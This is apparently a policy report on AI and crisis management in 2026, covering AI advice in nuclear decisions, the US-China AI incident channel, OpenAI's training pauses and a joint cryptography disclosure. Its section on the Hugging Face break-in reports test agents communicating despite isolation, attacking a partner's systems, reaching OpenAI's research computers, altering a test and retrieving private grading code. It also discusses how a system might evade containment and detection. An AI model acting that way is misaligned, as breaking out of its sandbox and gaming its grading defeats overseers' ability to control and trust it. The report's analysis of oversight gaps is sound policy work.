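Seven of the nine nuclear powers have said that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that AI could still influence the decision by shaping the assessments and options that leaders see. A president who approves every strike may be choosing from a list that a model helped to write, using its forecast of what the enemy will do. Payne's games suggest that such forecasts could be wrong exactly when the enemy becomes desperate.

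Aides could catch some problems by asking the same question several times, changing the order of the options and trying more than one model, much as Jensen and colleagues recommend for researchers. Aides could also replace one country's name with another. A country's situation can justify different advice, but the aides should be able to explain why the answer changed.

Consistency is not enough, however. In Touchent's test, GPT-5.2 extremely consistently recommended a strike that its side did not need. Leaders would still need human advisers who understood the crisis well enough to reject a confident recommendation, and the exercises with officials suggest that too few people in government understand AI well enough to do this.

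Aides should be especially careful with deadlines. An AI model used as an adviser may recommend something far more aggressive if it is told that the president must act by midnight than if it is told there is a week. Before passing on such a recommendation, aides could ask the model again without the deadline. If the advice changes, they should tell the president that the deadline may be the reason for the original recommendation.

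## What governments and laboratories did in 2026

American players who faced runaway AI agents in RAND's exercises wished they had a back channel to Beijing. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create one, along with a regular dialogue about AI. Two real incidents, in July and December, give some idea of how companies and governments behave when AI causes trouble.

### The talks of 2024

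The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials met Chinese diplomats in private. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology companies. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before President Biden left office.

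After Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments announced that they agreed humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either government, because neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and neither could check whether the other was keeping its word. But it gave later negotiators wording that both sides had already accepted.

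AI came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), that meeting moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for US-China talks.

### One agreement in two vocabularies

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. Beijing had not said by the next day whether it would accept (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). By the end of that week, when Xi finished a state visit to Washington, he and the US president had agreed to set one up.

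The White House published its account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
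| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the new channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, including today's chatbots, rather than AI far better than humans at nearly everything. He prefers the term because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Chinese statements in September, October and November continued to use "AI". The difference is harmless in a press release, but an urgent warning of a "super intelligence incident" could alarm a reader in Beijing far more than the sender intended.

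Neither text defines an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but the published agreement omits that condition. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). By contrast, the American and Soviet navies settled such details in their 1972 agreement.

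### Why the Treasury is in charge

The agreement came out of trade talks in which Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng to discuss economic disputes. China Daily's report on the talks, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), covers AI in a single sentence at the end.

The trade negotiators had the advantage of already meeting regularly and having recent practice in reaching deals. They also kept the most divisive subject, American controls on exports of AI chips, out of the proposal. But a Treasury secretary does not command troops or run a spy agency, and employs few people who could explain why an AI system has gone wrong. The American side in Geneva had included national security staff.

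Relying on trade officials also makes the channel easier to lose. In August 2022, after the US House Speaker visited Taiwan, China cancelled military talks with the United States and suspended talks on climate change, an unrelated issue. A new tariff dispute could close the AI dialogue in the same way, perhaps just when the two governments needed it.

The two militaries also agreed in September to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. If an AI system attacked a military network, that memorandum might matter more than the arrangement on AI.

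### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported him saying that the two sides were still establishing the channel, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

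On 19 November, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year. Xi called for closer communication to guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told NBC that they both wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

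Bessent described the most specific result the next day. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is less firm because Xinhua's account contains only Xi's general appeal for human control.

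The promise is vague. In the same interview, Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" ones, and an automatic response to a cyberattack might count as neither major nor an operation. If a general approved a target list drawn up by an AI system, that would count as human involvement. Neither government has described a way to check compliance.

It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. The promised exchange may have been the leaders' conversation, which is how The Korea Times interpreted the White House's wording in September. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mentions a working session of experts or an open channel. The channel is best regarded as a plan until one of the governments says who will answer messages sent through it.

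Russia is not part of these arrangements, though it has more nuclear warheads than China and its last arms treaty with the United States, New START, expired in February. Trump, Xi and President Putin met in Shenzhen on the same day and issued a declaration on peace. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. summit a landmark to go down in history* (2026) reports an agreement to prevent conflict and confrontation but does not mention AI.

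### What each government wants

Trump's statements about the danger from AI changed several times in ten weeks. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a "hoax"*). Less than two weeks later he agreed to the incident channel, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force"*).

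By early November Trump was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He told foreign leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

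Trump's remarks have varied so much from month to month that a Chinese official could not easily tell from them whether he takes the danger seriously. American policy has been steadier. The administration will talk, but it won't accept rules that might make the United States lose its lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent argued that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using.

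China's public position is more consistent. In September the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to use the dialogue and work together to prevent the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). In October he asked for "globally applicable rules and standards" and for AI to stay under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

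China is behind in AI, so it would benefit from shared rules even if its leaders thought the danger small. Its record on specific rules is also mixed. In September 2024 about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed non-binding principles for military AI at a conference in Seoul, but China did not. Wang's statements therefore show that China wants a say in the rules, but they are weak evidence that it would accept inspectors in its data centres.

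Good relations between Trump and Xi have not settled the dispute over technology. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug at a meeting that left the disagreements over AI chips and export controls unchanged.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when the agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. METR investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

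OpenAI later disclosed, in an account Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195*, that some agents had also reached its own research computers. The company called the break-in a "warning shot".

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Five agents reach OpenAI's research computers, change the settings of a test and retrieve private grading code |
| August | METR publishes its investigation |
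| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models after a research model gains limited access to the internet |
| 1 October | OpenAI ends that pause |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI's staff were the people best able to explain the agents' behaviour, but they did not notice the attack as it happened. Tracing the attack took days.

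OpenAI also had the most power to act once it knew, because it was running the test. Hugging Face could defend its own systems but could not switch off the attacker. No official had to approve OpenAI's response, and probably none could have ordered a faster one, given the gaps in legal authority that the Center for a New American Security had found a year earlier.

It is unclear when the companies first told a government, and the law may not have required them to. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also requires them to report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in met neither test. The US and Chinese governments had not yet agreed on a channel through which Washington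 could have explained to Beijing what was happening.

The harm was limited partly because the large group of agents was looking for the scoring rules of a test, and so had little reason to destroy anything or to hide for long. It also helped that OpenAI controlled the test they came from. Nobody had designed either circumstance as a safeguard, so the outcome depended a good deal on luck.

California sued OpenAI four months later, claiming that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A large judgment could make every laboratory more careful, but a court can't help contain an attack in progress.

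### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work twice after the break-in. The August pause, which Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, covered some reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped its best models because one of them had gained limited internet access, which seems to have been a smaller lapse than the one that led to the August pause. Designers of emergency plans want companies to react to early warnings like this.

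In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Staff must also write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough, and a review must take place before a model moves from research to use by employees or the public.

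The new system's ability to carry out an order in 35 seconds would have made little difference in July. If tracing the attack took only two days, that was still nearly 5,000 times as long. How soon somebody would know to give the order matters more, and no figure for that is public.

The pauses also delayed progress very little. The second lasted 11 days, about a tenth of the time METR's time horizons take to double, so even if progress had stopped completely, OpenAI would have lost about 7 percent growth in the length of tasks its models can do. In a 12-month pause, it would lose a tenfold increase. A company's willingness to accept the small loss is very weak evidence that it would accept the large one, especially if a competitor kept working.

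A foreign government could not have relied on the September pause anyway. Equipment for checking what a data centre is computing exists only as prototypes, so Beijing would have had to take OpenAI's word. By coincidence, the pause began on the day Bessent proposed the alert system in Manhattan. A research model with limited internet access would probably not have counted as a national security threat, so Washington would have had no reason to mention it under his proposal. Yet a nervous rival would most like to hear about early signs of this kind while there is still time to discuss them.

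### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. Their statement does not name the algorithms or explain the methods. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and they say the weaknesses don't affect the newer American encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

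| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2 December | The companies have told the US government |
| 2 December | The National Security Agency (NSA) urges the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards |
| Early December | Britain's cybersecurity agency, briefed by the United States, confirms that the discovery is new and valid |
| 5 December | The companies tell the public |

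The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* is the source for the British part of this timeline. The British agency also distinguishes these weaknesses from the findings of four papers Anthropic had published on 30 November about another branch of cryptography.

Here the companies themselves noticed the problem in their laboratories. It is unclear how long they waited before telling Washington, but the government knew at least three days before the public did. This looks like a great improvement on July, though some of it is due to the kind of problem involved. A mathematical discovery has no effect until somebody uses or publishes it, so the companies had time to consult lawyers, officials and each other, which they would not have in an attack by 700 agents.

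The NSA can set rules for the networks that carry American military secrets, but it could only ask the companies for restraint. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked them to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research*. The joint statement announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks.

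Secrecy and an existing replacement limited the harm. American standards for the newer kind of encryption had been available since 2024. *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048*, from the news site Bloomingbit, reports that one of the main encryption standards in online finance was not broken.

Secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third could do so with a model of similar ability, and the best openly available models are only months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving to the newer standards in the first half of 2027. Most organisations will be slower. In 2022, for example, the US government gave itself until 2035 for much of its own move. Even a quick move would not protect messages that spies have already recorded, if the weaknesses help in reading them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues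 in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* for careful disclosure without slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

There is no public sign that the US government warned China. The likely reason is that the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. China could use an exact warning to repair its own systems, but also to attack vulnerable systems in other countries. However, Chinese officials now know that American companies have found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and that an American spy agency heard about them first. Without a warning, they may reasonably assume that the agency has used those weaknesses against China.

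This makes the December case the harder test for an incident channel. After an accident like the one at Hugging Face, the responsible government suffers some embarrassment by sharing the facts, but may prevent a war. When the facts can themselves be used as a weapon, a government that shares them gives up an advantage. An agreement that treats both cases as "incidents" will probably work only for accidents.

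### What small incidents can reveal

Neither case came close to the extreme scenarios. Both companies in the July incident were American, so no government had to decide whether another was attacking it. Nobody believed that the outcome of the AI race depended on an 11-day pause or on three days' silence about a mathematical result. The agents had narrow aims and came from a test that OpenAI controlled, whereas a system trying to evade control could have copied itself elsewhere and avoided detection.

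A company's incentive to disclose would also weaken as the stakes rose. A laboratory can win praise for responsibly announcing a flaw in old encryption, but announcing that its AI has begun to improve itself rapidly would invite sabotage, theft and perhaps a government takeover. The US government would have its own reasons for silence, since alerting Beijing could reveal how far ahead the United States was.

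Two cases are also very few. Even if half of all such incidents turned into disasters, there would be a one in four chance that neither of these two did. They are not a fair sample either, because incidents become public only when someone notices them and chooses, or is forced, to disclose them.

The events of July deserve more weight than those of December, because failures in small incidents are more informative than successes. A company that handles a slow problem well may still be overwhelmed by a fast one. But if a company takes days to learn that its own agents are attacking a partner's website, there is no reason to expect it to do better against a more capable system that is trying to avoid detection.

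### Whether the tools are adapting

An optimist can point to the speed of the response. Within five months of the break-in, an outside evaluator had published its findings, OpenAI had paused twice, the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, and two fierce competitors had made a joint disclosure. Washington and Moscow took eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on their hotline. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability more durable, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Baker found that nuclear inspections also started small.

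A sceptic would say that companies made the decisions. OpenAI chose when to stop and when to start again. Anthropic and OpenAI chose whom to tell about the cryptography, and when the NSA reportedly asked for a pause, they announced something milder. Governments learned of events from companies and could verify little of what they were told. The summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis*, and the arrangements announced afterwards contain no limits, inspections or penalties. Iranian drones also hit commercial data centres that year, so some kinds of restraint weakened even as diplomatic talks took place.

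The record of 2026 supports the optimist's view that governments and laboratories were moving in the right direction, but also the sceptic's view that their measures were weak. Communication improved, and it is the easiest measure to agree on, because a government can accept a telephone line without giving up any chips. Nothing that either government or any laboratory did that year required it to accept a serious loss for the sake of safety, as a treaty or a long pause would. The year's events are therefore good evidence that rivals can agree to talk about AI, but hardly any evidence that they would agree to stop developing it.

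Better communication would still be useful, if it works. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could name the officials who will answer messages on the channel, define two or three kinds of incident that each side must report, and give the laboratories a way to reach those officials at any hour. They could also have the channel's operators exchange regular test messages, as operators of the Washington–Moscow line do.
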